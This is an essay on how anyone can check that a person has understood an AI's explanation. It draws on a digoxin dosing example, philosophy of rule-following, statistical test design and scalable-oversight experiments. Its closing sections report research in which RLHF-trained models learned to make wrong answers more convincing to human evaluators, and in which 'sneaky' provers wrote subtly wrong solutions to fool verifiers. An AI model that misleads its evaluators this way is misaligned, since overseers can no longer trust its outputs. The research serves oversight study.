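# Verifying that a person has understood an AI's explanation, and the regress of examiners

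## Why checking someone's understanding needs an examiner who already understands

A comprehension check is any procedure for finding out whether a person has understood an explanation, such as a school exam or a nurse asking a patient to repeat instructions. Every check has an examiner, whoever or whatever sets the questions and marks the answers. It also has an answer key, which contains the answers the examiner counts as right. People now need such checks for explanations from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, because doctors, engineers and officials act on these systems' advice and remain responsible for the result.

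The examiner has to know the right answers, and someone needs grounds for believing that they do. Those grounds usually come from another examiner, but then someone needs grounds for believing that examiner too. Philosophers call this repeating pattern a regress. In most of life it ends at a human expert, but it may have nowhere to end when an AI knows more than any person available to mark the answers.

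Here is a case to work with. A hospital patient has taken digoxin, a heart drug, for years, and a doctor has just added amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat. An AI that reviews prescriptions advises the hospital pharmacist to halve the digoxin dose and explains why: amiodarone slows the removal of digoxin from the body, so on the old dose the amount in the blood would climb to a dangerous level. The pharmacist reads this, says that it makes sense, and halves the dose. A colleague must now find out whether he has understood. (The interaction between the two drugs is real. The hospital and its AI are imaginary.)

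### Three things the pharmacist might understand

He might understand the explanation's words well enough to restate them and answer questions about them. He might understand the AI's actual reasons, meaning whatever in the system produced the advice, which may differ from the reasons in the explanation. Perhaps the AI halves the dose because pharmacists usually did so in the records it learned from, and the explanation's point about slower removal played no part. Or he might understand the pharmacology, meaning what the drugs do in a body, which doesn't depend on any AI's explanation.

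In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, the philosopher Petri Ylikoski (2009) argues that understanding is not an experience but an ability to draw correct conclusions about what would happen if things were different. The more of these what-if questions a person can answer, and the more varied they are, the deeper the person's understanding. The scope of a subject is the full set of questions that someone who understands it should be able to answer, and any real test can ask only a few of them.

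So the colleague might ask about the pharmacology: "The doctor stops the amiodarone today. What do you do with the digoxin tomorrow?" The old digoxin dose would still be too high, because amiodarone stays in the body for weeks or months after the last tablet. The AI's explanation didn't mention this, so a pharmacist who had followed every word of it could still make the tempting mistake of putting the dose straight back up.

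A different question, about the AI's reasons, is whether it would still advise halving the dose if a blood test showed that the patient's digoxin level was already low. Knowing pharmacology isn't enough to answer this, since the AI may not use blood test results. A clerk who knew no pharmacology could predict the AI's advice rather well after noticing that it halves the dose whenever both drugs appear on a chart.

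Researchers who test AI explanations on people face the same problem. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) points out that studies often test whether users can simulate a model (predict what it will do), and that success at this does not directly establish that they understood the explanation. For example, users may mistake an explanation of one decision for a rule about all of them.

Two tests of a person's understanding can disagree even when both are about the same thing. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants used explanations to try to work out an AI's decision rule, then predicted its decisions in 20 further trials. Seventeen stated the rule correctly, but only 8 of those 17 predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions, where guessing would get about 10 right. The numbers are small, and the paper treats the stated rule as an exploratory measure. Still, an examiner who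 had asked only for the rule would have passed nine people who fell short on prediction, and it isn't obvious which result she should believe.

### The regress in two branches

Suppose the colleague settles on the pharmacology. The regress then has two branches. One concerns the answer key:

1. To mark the pharmacist's answers, the colleague needs an answer key.
2. To have good grounds for trusting the key, she needs someone who understands the pharmacology, either herself or the person who wrote the key.
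3. To have good grounds for thinking that this person understands, she needs a comprehension check of that person.
4. That check needs an answer key, which leads back to step 1.

The other branch concerns validity, the degree to which passing a test depends on the understanding that the test is supposed to measure:

5. A pass is evidence of understanding only if the test is valid.
6. To show that the test is valid, somebody must try it on people who understand and on people who don't, and find that it separates them.
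7. To sort people into those two groups, somebody needs a way of telling who understands, and that is another test.
8. The other test must be valid too, which leads back to step 5.

A test can fail because of its question or its answer key, even when the other is sound. If the colleague asks only "Why did the AI halve the dose?", anyone who has memorised the explanation will pass, even if her answer key is correct. If she asks the good question about stopping amiodarone but wrongly believes that the dose should go back up the next day, she will fail a pharmacist who knows better and pass one who shares her mistake.

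An examiner can't tell from a test result whether they understood the subject well enough to judge it. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a general version of this point in a formal model of evaluation designed mainly for AI examinees. Evaluators can certify only the differences they can detect, so a pass from an evaluator too coarse for the task looks the same as a pass from an adequate one. Only a sharper evaluator could find out how coarse the first one is, but that evaluator would have the same problem, and Mahran concludes that this series has no privileged end.

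Steps 3 and 7 are the most open to dispute, because they demand a further check where people normally just accept something. Nobody has ever continued the series of checks for long. The colleague stops at her textbook or her old professor, trusts it or him without a further check, and does the marking. The argument limits how confident she can be, because she has no better reason to trust the pharmacist's pass than to trust the textbook. It does not prove that nobody can ever know who understands what.

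### Plato's doctor and Weber's detector

The answer-key branch goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides* (translated by W.R.M. Lamb, 1927), in which Socrates and Critias discuss a supposed "science of science", a general skill at telling knowledge from ignorance. Socrates asks whether a man who had only this skill could tell a doctor from someone pretending to be one. He would have to judge whether the doctor's statements about health and disease are true and his treatments right, which requires knowing medicine. Without that knowledge, he could establish at most that the doctor knows something or other. Socrates concludes that only a "fellow-artist", someone with the same craft, can tell a true practitioner from a false one.

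Socrates later suggests that the general skill still has some use, because a person who has it will be better at probing what others know of subjects he has also learned himself. That seems right about the colleague. Her talent for writing questions that someone reciting memorized words would fail is useful, provided she also knows how long amiodarone stays in the body. But Socrates does not discuss in this passage how anyone identified the doctor who is to do the examining. By his own argument, that would take someone who already knows medicine, and that person would have to be identified in the same way, which starts a regress.

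The closest parallel for the validity branch comes from physics. In 1969 Joseph Weber, at the University of Maryland, claimed to have detected gravitational waves, very faint disturbances predicted by Einstein's general theory of relativity. *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Tim Elmo Feiten's seminar slides on the sociologist Harry Collins's book *Changing Order*, describes the apparatus. Weber suspended a large aluminium bar in a vacuum and used crystals to turn its vibrations into an electrical signal, in which he counted about seven significant peaks a day. Six other detectors then found nothing.

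Either Weber's detector was faulty or the other six were. Collins called the difficulty of deciding which the experimenter's regress, and he restates it in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (2018). Running such an experiment is a skill that nobody can fully write down, so the only reliable sign that someone has run it properly is that it gives the right result. In this case, physicists disagreed about what the right result was. They needed a good detector to learn whether the waves were there, but they couldn't tell whether a detector was good without already knowing whether the waves were there. Steps 5 to 8 describe the same problem, with a test in place of the detector and understanding in place of the waves.

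The physicists whom Collins interviewed between 1972 and 1975 relied on other signs of quality, which, in the passages Feiten quotes, included the experimenter's personality, his university's prestige, his past failures and even his nationality. The negative results did not settle the dispute by themselves, since Weber criticised all six rival experiments and his own critics found fault with five of them. Collins (2011) recalls that by about 1975 no one believed Weber had seen the waves, though Weber himself maintained that he had until his death in 2000. Collins attributes much of this consensus to certain scientists who worked hard to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent.

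Allan Franklin, a philosopher of physics, argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) that the community made a reasoned judgement, and that Collins makes the episode sound less rational than it was. Weber's critics exchanged data and analysis programs, calibrated their detectors with pulses of known energy, and found no signal even when they ran his preferred analysis on their own data. Weber also admitted to a programming error that had produced spurious coincidences between his two detectors. Franklin seems to have the stronger argument about this case. No formal rule settled the question, but the evidence heavily favoured Weber's critics.

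The structure of Collins's argument still holds, and his own contrast case shows where it applies. He had also studied scientists who were trying to copy a new kind of laser, and said there was "never any doubt about when one was working and when it was not" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*). A builder who had missed something found out at once. Franklin considers the gravitational-wave case untypical of physics. The regress is therefore a serious problem only where people can't recognise success independently of the procedure being tested, and that can change. After gravitational waves were detected in September 2015, Collins wrote that physicists would from then on be able to judge the competence of such experiments by their outcomes.

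When an AI has only just found a reason, anyone who writes a test of whether people understand it is in the same position as the physicists in 1972. If everyone fails the test, perhaps nobody has understood the reason, or perhaps the test is bad.

### Why the pharmacist's own word does not settle it

The colleague could avoid all this by asking the pharmacist whether he understands, since he has access to his own mind and she doesn't.

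In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on how well people judge their own understanding. They first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a version in which participants rated their understanding of how 48 things work, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote out, step by step, how four of them work. Next they tried to answer a question that only someone who knew the mechanism could answer, and then read an expert's explanation. Ylikoski reports that they re-rated their initial knowledge after each of these stages.

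The ratings fell sharply from one stage to the next, and many participants were shocked at how little they knew. Rozenblit and Keil named the effect the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as national capitals), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta), so general overconfidence doesn't explain it.

They suggested four causes. People mistake what they can see while looking at an object for something they hold in their heads. They understand what a part does (brakes stop the car) and take this for understanding how it does it. Explanations have no obvious end, which makes it hard for people to test themselves. And people explain things so rarely that they have little record of failing. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* later gave an account similar to the second cause, in which people confuse knowing how to operate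 a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. The pharmacist is at risk of this confusion. He knows that he should halve the dose, and that may feel to him like knowing why.

His training may not protect him either. *Understanding, fast and shallow* notes that researchers have reported the illusion in experts as well as novices, and Ylikoski hypothesizes that it is common among scientists.

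The source of an explanation can matter too. Brown University (2016) reported on experiments by Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb, who gave volunteers brief descriptions of phenomena without explaining them. In the fourth experiment, 257 volunteers rated their own understanding at 2.10 on average when the researchers told them that scientists understood the phenomenon, and at 1.90 otherwise. The difference is small, but the people who gave the higher ratings had learned nothing more about how the phenomenon worked. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) makes the plausible prediction that such illusions will grow as people get answers easily from AI systems and other sources they take for authorities.

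Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one phenomenon also exposes people's illusion of understanding an unrelated one. A lower self-rating may therefore reflect greater modesty in general rather than the discovery of a particular gap. A change in self-ratings also can't show by itself which rating was more accurate, so somebody has to judge the explanations. In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (2024), five judges did this, and the researchers compared their ratings with people's self-ratings. In the original experiments, the expert's explanation served a similar purpose. The research that discredits self-report thus depends on examiners who already understand what is being explained.

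Self-report is easy to collect, and researchers still use it. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* (2026) describes two randomised experiments on AI-simplified explanations of treatments for insomnia and nicotine dependence. Participants rated their own understanding on five items and said how clear they found the text, but nobody tested what they knew. Such ratings are good evidence of how clear a text feels, but they are a proxy for understanding.

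### How ordinary life stops the regress

In the digoxin case, the colleague can stop the regress at several points. She learned about amiodarone from teachers, who learned about it from pharmacologists, and she takes their word for it. The pharmacist's licence shows that his profession has already examined him. In *Folkscience*, a review of research on everyday theories, Keil (2003) argues that people make up for their sketchy knowledge partly through an ability to judge and rely on what other people know (the division of cognitive labour). In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) extends the argument to scientists. He suggests that their own understanding may not be so different from a layperson's, and he attributes their success to how they learn to draw on the understanding of others.

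This works, but Ylikoski notes that a scientist isn't competent to directly judge work outside her narrow field, so she relies on reputation and the general standing of the field. These are again proxies, similar to the criteria Collins collected in his interviews. They are reasonable guides as long as someone further along the chain can judge the work directly.

The last ordinary way to stop the regress is to look at results in practice. A blood test after the change of dose shows whether the digoxin level is safe, much as a laser visibly works or doesn't. This is also the natural reply to Socrates, since a patient can notice that he has recovered without knowing any medicine. The reply has limits, because people sometimes recover under bad doctors and die under good ones, but results over many cases are some evidence of a doctor's skill.

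Suppose instead that the AI advises a different dose because of a relation among the patient's laboratory values that no human has worked out. The pharmacist studies the AI's explanation for a week and says he understands it. His colleague's teachers can't help her check this, because none of them learned the relation. The pharmacist's licence doesn't help either, because it certifies his grasp of the pharmacology that his examiners knew. His reputation may make her more willing to believe him, but he earned it on problems that other people could check.

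A colleague who doesn't understand the explanation herself can still get some evidence from results. Blood tests can show that the AI's advice was good, but a pharmacist who followed it without understanding it would get the same blood tests. To learn whether he understood, the colleague would have to take the AI away, let him set doses for new patients, and see how they do. Even this tells her little unless the patients differ enough that a memorised rule of thumb would fail, and she has to choose those patients without knowing the reason behind the advice. In medicine, this test also means letting someone whose understanding is in doubt treat sick people.

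If the pharmacist does badly in such a trial, he has probably not understood. But the colleague doesn't know whether he has understood if no one can arrange the trial. The pharmacist may have grasped the new relation correctly and completely, even though nobody can test him on it. Similarly, a physicist who really had detected gravitational waves in 1969 could have faced the same contrary reports as Weber, despite being right.

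The regress makes understanding harder to verify, but no harder to achieve. A clearer explanation helps a pharmacist who has failed to understand, but it doesn't help a colleague tell whether he has understood. For that, she needs a better answer key, a better test or some other stopping point. Until she has one, a hospital that lets him act only on reasons someone can verify will sometimes overrule him when he is right, and a hospital that takes his word will sometimes trust him when he only feels that he is right.

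## How many questions a test needs when the answers are known

Suppose the colleague has a perfect answer key for the pharmacology of digoxin, so nobody needs to check her. She still can't ask the pharmacist everything. *Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) shows how much an examiner can conclude from the questions she does ask. Leyton-Brown and Shoham had AI systems in mind, but their theory covers any agent that answers questions, including a person.

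### A definition of understanding that a test can use

Nobody simply understands. People understand arithmetic, or magnetism, or how to dose digoxin, so the definition starts from a subject, which Leyton-Brown and Shoham call a domain. It has four parts:

- a set of questions
- a probability distribution over the questions, which gives more weight to some than to others (because they come up more often, say, or matter more)
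- a set of possible answers, including "I don't know"
- a scoring function, which gives each answer to each question a mark from 0 to 1.

The first two parts make up the scope, and the scoring function is an answer key that allows partial credit. A mark of 0 means the answer is ridiculous, such as doubling the digoxin dose because the patient has started amiodarone. The mark for "I don't know" depends on the question. It might be 0 if the question is whether amiodarone raises or lowers the digoxin level, and nearly 1 if the question is what this patient's level will be in three weeks, to two decimal places.

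Someone understands the subject if their average mark over the whole scope reaches a passing grade, for example 0.7, and their probability of giving a ridiculous answer to a question drawn from the distribution stays below a very low threshold. To set the threshold, the examiner can pick a test length, say 100 questions, that someone who understands should get through without a ridiculous answer 95% of the time. This gives a threshold of about one ridiculous answer in 2,000 questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham don't require a probability of zero, because no finite test can distinguish zero from a very small probability, and because people who understand a subject do have odd lapses.

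The second condition catches rare, serious errors that an average hides. A pharmacist who answers 98% of questions perfectly and doubles the dose in the other 2% has an excellent average, but no hospital should let him dispense digoxin.

On this definition, understanding is nothing more than answering well. Leyton-Brown and Shoham take this from the philosopher Charles Peirce, who held that our idea of a thing consists entirely in our idea of its practical effects. So a person who had memorised a good answer to every question in the scope would count as understanding it. Nobody could do this for the scopes they have in mind, which are enormous and include every natural rephrasing of each question.

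### What a perfect score on 20 questions leaves open

The examiner draws some number *n* of questions at random from the distribution, each independently of the others, and marks the answers. She then works out which true scores are compatible with the score she observed. For this she needs a measure of how far apart two scores are:

d(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y))

Here x is the observed average and y is a candidate for the true one. The measure d(x, y) is zero when the two are equal and grows as they move apart. She keeps every y for which d(x, y) is at most ln(1/δ)/n, where δ is the risk of error she accepts. This rule is a form of the Chernoff bound, a standard result about how far the average of a random sample is likely to differ from the true average. With more questions, the limit shrinks and she keeps fewer candidates. She does the same for the share of ridiculous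 answers.

She passes the person if the lowest surviving average reaches the passing grade and the highest surviving rate of ridiculous answers is within the threshold. She fails them if even the highest surviving average is below the passing grade, or if even the lowest surviving rate of ridiculous answers is above the threshold. For a fail she halves δ, because that verdict can be wrong in two ways. Otherwise she draws no conclusion and needs more questions.

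The table gives results for δ = 0.05. All rows come from *Understanding Understanding* except the one for 20 questions, which uses the same formulas for a quiz of ordinary length.

| Questions asked | Lowest true average that an observed 0.9 supports | Highest rate of ridiculous answers after seeing none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.55 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.67 | 14% |
| 100 | 0.81 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.3% |
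| 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.03% |

Establishing a decent average takes fairly few questions. If the passing grade is 0.7, an average of 0.9 on 100 questions is comfortably enough, but the same average on 20 questions falls just short. Ruling out ridiculous answers takes many more. To show that they occur less than once in 2,000 answers, a person must give nearly 6,000 answers in a row, none of them ridiculous. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest roughly 1,000 questions for the average and 10,000 for ridiculous answers, and they accept that no school test could be that long. Marking 10,000 answers at $10 each, which is within the range they report for human marking, would cost $100,000.

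In a test that the colleague could really give, she asks the pharmacist 20 random questions and marks each one right or wrong. Suppose he gets all 20 right. If he would get a share p of the whole scope wrong, his chance of a perfect score is (1 − p)^20. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. So after a perfect score, the colleague still can't rule out at the 95% level that he would get nearly one question in seven wrong. Someone who gets one in ten wrong will score 20 out of 20 about one time in eight. To bring the bound down to 5% she needs 59 right answers in a row, and to bring it down to 1% she needs 299. With a single question the bound is 95%, so she learns very little about him from one right answer.

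The same calculation applies to surgeons who have never seen a particular complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, point out that having no complications in n operations is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3/n, provided n is above 30. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, show that this rule approximates an exact limit, the formula used here for the pharmacist.

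The 95% means that a person who doesn't understand has at most a 5% chance of passing, not that 95% of the people who pass understand. If the colleague examined only people who don't understand, every pass she gave would be a mistake.

To judge how likely this pharmacist is to understand, the colleague has to combine his score with what she already knew about him. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends doing this openly whenever the data contain no failures, instead of reporting only a cautious upper bound. Suppose that nine in ten licensed pharmacists get 1% of the scope wrong and the rest get 20% wrong. After a perfect score on 20 questions, a pharmacist has a 99.8% chance of belonging to the better group. If the proportions are reversed among clerks, a clerk with the same score has an 89% chance. The extra confidence in the pharmacist comes from his licence,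 and so from earlier examiners, whom she has to trust.

The bounds also depend on how she picks the questions. The formula doesn't apply if she asks her 20 favourites, because they aren't a random sample. Nor does it apply to 20 questions about the same patient, since a person who has misjudged that patient once will probably do so again.

### Asking for the procedure

Teachers can ask fewer questions by adding "explain your answer" to each one. Leyton-Brown and Shoham show that this works because, when a person explains a method that applies to many other questions, the examiner can give credit for those questions without asking them. The method has to be an unambiguous procedure, such as an equation or a lookup table, and not just a plausible string of words.

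In their example, half the scope is multiplication and half is literature. Once a person has given a procedure for multiplying, the examiner can ask all her questions about literature. Each literature question then tightens the bound on the rate of ridiculous answers about as much as two questions drawn from the whole scope would, and the bound on the average about as much as four would.

In the digoxin case, suppose the pharmacist describes a correct procedure for adjusting the dose when a patient starts, takes or stops amiodarone, and this covers 80% of the scope. His colleague draws 20 random questions from the other 20%, which concerns other drugs, and he answers them all correctly. His error rate on that part could still be as high as 14%, which is just under 3% of the whole scope. Without the procedure, his colleague would have needed more than 100 questions to establish a limit that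 low.

This reduction in questions depends on two assumptions, which Leyton-Brown and Shoham state explicitly. The first is that the person actually used the procedure they describe. The pharmacist may have memorized it from the AI's explanation while halving doses out of habit. The second is that the person would apply the procedure reliably to every question it covers. The nine participants mentioned earlier apparently did not, since they stated an AI's decision rule correctly but predicted its decisions poorly.

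The colleague can test both assumptions by asking some of the questions that the procedure covers. But then she is sampling again, and after 20 right answers the error rate for that part of the scope could still be as high as the same 14%. She also has to know which questions the procedure covers and what marks its answers would earn, which the theory assumes. An answer key alone isn't enough for this. A clerk could use one to mark "halve the dose" as right, but to judge how far a procedure extends and where it would start to give bad answers, the colleague needs to know some pharmacology.

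### The pupil who writes 1004

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein raises a problem that a longer test doesn't solve. A teacher trains a pupil to write number series on command. Given the order "+2", the pupil correctly writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he went on in the same way. Ginsborg (2020), in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, reports Wittgenstein's comment that such a pupil naturally understands the order as other people would understand an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000. Every number the pupil wrote up to 1000 fits both that rule and the one the teacher meant.

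The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known version of the problem in 1982. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes it. Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she always meant a different function, "quus", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All her past answers fit quus as well as plus. If she appeals to a general rule in her mind, the sceptic asks how she meant the words of that rule. The sceptic concludes that no fact about her makes it true that she meant plus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* stresses that Kripke offered this only as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", and scholars still dispute whether Wittgenstein would have accepted it.

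Even an examiner who sets aside the conclusion about meaning has a problem, because any finite set of right answers fits more than one rule. Random sampling solves part of this problem. If the pharmacist follows a wrong rule, 20 random questions will miss it only about 1% of the time when it differs from the right one on a fifth of the scope, but 36% of the time when it differs on a twentieth. The 14% bound therefore also limits how much of the scope a hidden exception could take up.

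Sampling can't rule out an exception or show where one would be. The pharmacist might mishandle every patient with failing kidneys, and such patients might appear in only 2% of the questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham could reply that a rare enough exception is compatible with understanding. That is fair if the exception is harmless, but it makes the verdict depend on how much weight the distribution gives each kind of patient. The examiner has to know that kidneys matter before she can give those patients more weight.

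Kripke's own solution is to give up the search for a fact inside the person. We may say that someone means addition if her answers agree with the community's often enough, especially in simple cases, and her mistakes aren't often bizarre, as 5 would be for 68 + 57. This standard closely resembles Leyton-Brown and Shoham's two conditions, a good average and almost no ridiculous answers. It depends on a community that already knows how to add. Critics such as the philosopher Paul Boghossian object that if there are no facts about following rules, there is also no fact about whether someone has followed Kripke's rule for calling people adders.

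Other philosophers look for the missing fact in a person's dispositions, meaning what she would answer if asked, even to questions nobody asks. Some sums are too large for any human brain, so there may be no answer she would give. That matters less for a pharmacist, whose scope contains no such questions. Mistakes are a bigger problem for this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Smith, who answers 28 to 19 + 19 because she never carries. If her dispositions determine what she means, then she means addition without carrying, and 28 is correct. To call it a mistake, an examiner needs a standard that doesn't come from Smith's own answers, so the appeal to dispositions leaves the examiner as dependent on an answer key as before.

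David Lewis answered that plus is a more natural rule than quus, which has an arbitrary exception, and that we should credit people with the more natural rule. Many examiners probably reason this way without noticing. But Lewis's answer still accepts that a person's answers alone don't show which rule they are following, and reasoning this way can mislead an examiner. "Halve the digoxin whenever amiodarone is on the chart" is simpler than the pharmacology, so an examiner who prefers simple rules would credit the pharmacist with the rule of thumb even when he understands more.

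John McDowell denies that we have to infer a rule from bare behaviour. On his view, someone who can count by twos can recognise that another person is doing so, and the puzzle arises only for an observer outside the practice. Ginsborg objects that the pupil is still learning, so he can't yet be applying a rule he has grasped. She thinks that writing 1004 after 1000 is wrong in a more basic way, because it doesn't fit what he wrote before. On either view, only someone who can continue the series can see that the pupil has gone wrong. Socrates similarly argued that only a doctor can tell whether someone else is a doctor.

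The most useful reply for an examiner is the empirical one in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people could misunderstand a concept in countless ways but in practice do so in only a few. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables (the middle line should have seven) will get every haiku wrong in the same way. The paper defines a keystone set as a minimal set of examples that nobody can judge entirely correctly while holding any of the misunderstandings people actually have. For Smith's mistake, the single question 19 + 19 is enough. In the digoxin case, the question about stopping amiodarone partly serves this purpose, because people who would put the dose straight back up will get it wrong.

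This explains how a short exam can work, and it makes the choice of questions more important than their number. It doesn't solve Kripke's problem, because it excludes quus as something no human would mean. That seems reasonable for arithmetic, since teachers have seen millions of children get it wrong. But Mancoridis and colleagues assume that human misunderstandings are few and predictable, and their experiments are on AI models. They also name definitions as a common keystone, which is hard to reconcile with the nine people who stated a rule correctly and then predicted badly. Above all, the examiner has to know the usual mistakes in advance, and she can learn them only from earlier learners whose answers somebody was able to mark.

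### What the examiner has to supply

The theory takes the scope and the scoring function as given. Even an expert can get the scope wrong by leaving out questions too obvious to occur to her. Leyton-Brown and Shoham mention this danger but are unsure how serious it is, because someone who lacked such basic knowledge would probably also fail some harder question.

Testing is harder for an examiner who knows less than the AI. If the AI has found a new relation among a patient's laboratory values, the colleague doesn't know which values matter, so she can't list the questions or decide how to weight them. She has no record of how people misunderstand the relation, because nobody has learned it yet. She might still recognise some ridiculous answers, such as a lethal dose, but a correct answer could also look ridiculous to her because it is new.

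An examiner can't make up for a faulty answer key by asking more questions. Suppose her key is wrong on one question in ten. A pharmacist who has understood the relation perfectly will score about 0.9 on average, while one who shares all her mistakes will score 1. If she asks 10,000 questions, the bounds on the first pharmacist's score will be 0.89 and 0.91, and she will become more certain, wrongly, that he understands less than the second.

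## Trying the check where experts know the answers

Before relying on a check where nobody knows the answers, people can try it where an expert knows them and keeps them hidden. The pharmacist's colleague would examine him on a drug interaction she has never studied, using only the AI's explanation and her own questions. A specialist in that interaction would then judge whether she was right about his understanding. If her method did well over many such trials, the hospital might trust it for interactions that no specialist understands.

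AI safety researchers have run experiments of this kind for several years, mostly to test scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Nearly all measure whether a person picks the right answer after hearing from an AI. People can do this without understanding what the AI told them, and the colleague wants to know whether the pharmacist understood.

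### Experts who stay out until the end

Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed the basic design, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which an AI's ability lies between that of less expert people and that of the best experts. The less expert people try to get good answers from the AI without the experts' help, and researchers then check those answers against the experts' own.

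Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned this into a research programme with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts supervise the AI by some method until they are satisfied, and the experts then mark the result. In the outer loop, researchers improve the method and run the inner loop again. They began with a very simple method, letting people question an AI model in a chat before answering. On two hard question-answering tasks, these people did better than both people working alone and the model alone.

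That looks like people learning from an AI and catching its errors, but there is a duller explanation. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, participants were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. Some participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. This strategy can beat both the person and the model, and it doesn't require anyone to follow an explanation. It also stops working once the AI knows everything the person knows. (People may have talked longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern, so the reanalysis doesn't settle how they got their answers.)

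Recchia and colleagues then ran a stricter test with 192 participants. Each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's answer was right on three of the four, and told participants only that it was right most of the time. Participants got 55% right before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. Someone who accepted all the model's answers without reading any explanation would have got 75%.

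The most telling cases are the 192 questions, one per participant, on which the model's answer was wrong. Participants still answered 72 of these correctly. In 20 of the 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Another 12 involved slips, prior knowledge, an outside source, or no useful information at all. In the remaining 40, participants had got the model to contradict itself or had put the right answer together from several of its replies. That takes skill, but a person who catches an AI contradicting itself about contract law has learned not to trust it on that question and may still know very little contract law.

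### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

A commenter on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* thought the most likely failure was an AI whose work looks good to its supervisors but isn't. Common training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) give some reason to worry about this. In RLHF, people rate an AI's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the AI then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This may make the AI better at the task, or only better at pleasing the raters.

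Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared how people judged an AI's answers before and after RLHF training. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a story, and could read both the story and the AI's argument for the answer. In the other, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. To determine which answers were correct, the researchers used readers with no time limit for the stories and about 34 tests per problem for the programs.

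| Task, and what the AI learned to satisfy | Evaluators' error rate before and after training | Share of wrong answers they accepted before and after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, a model of judgements on this task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, a model of general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, the two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

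The answers barely improved, but evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of them. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after the model's training, which is worse than flipping a coin. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds on average, against 540), so they weren't being lazy. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterwards some wrong programs passed all three to five tests. An examiner who writes her own questions has the same problem when a pupil's mistakes fall just outside what she thinks to ask.

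How far this generalises is in dispute. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique on the blog of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, found that during training on the story task the AI received only the opening of each story, which wasn't enough to determine the answer in about 86 to 88% of cases. The reward model received none of the story. Since the AI couldn't learn to answer correctly under those conditions, it is no surprise if it learned to sound right instead. With the full stories restored and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The critics tried this in only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study.

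The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training produces misleading AIs, but it weakens the measurements of people much less. Evaluators accepted most of the wrong answers even with the story in front of them, whatever made those answers so persuasive. A company without an answer key would have seen only that approval had gone up.

These verdicts are weak evidence of whether an evaluator understood the AI's argument. An evaluator could reach the right verdict by finding the answer in the story and ignoring the argument. An evaluator could also understand a false argument perfectly well, accept it, and come away with a false belief about the subject. Wen and colleagues found that after training, the AI's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing.

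### Solutions that a weaker model can check

If people accept bad explanations because they can't check them, it might help to train AIs to write explanations that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They call a solution legible if a reader can follow it well enough to spot any errors.

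Their method trains two AI models in alternating rounds. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small model, the verifier, built with roughly a thousandth of the computing power, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when its role is "helpful" and incorrect ones when its role is "sneaky". The sneaky solutions are added to the verifier's training material for the next round so that the same trick stops working.

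OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A sneaky solution from the third round multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three. The rest of its arithmetic was correct, so it arrived at 75.

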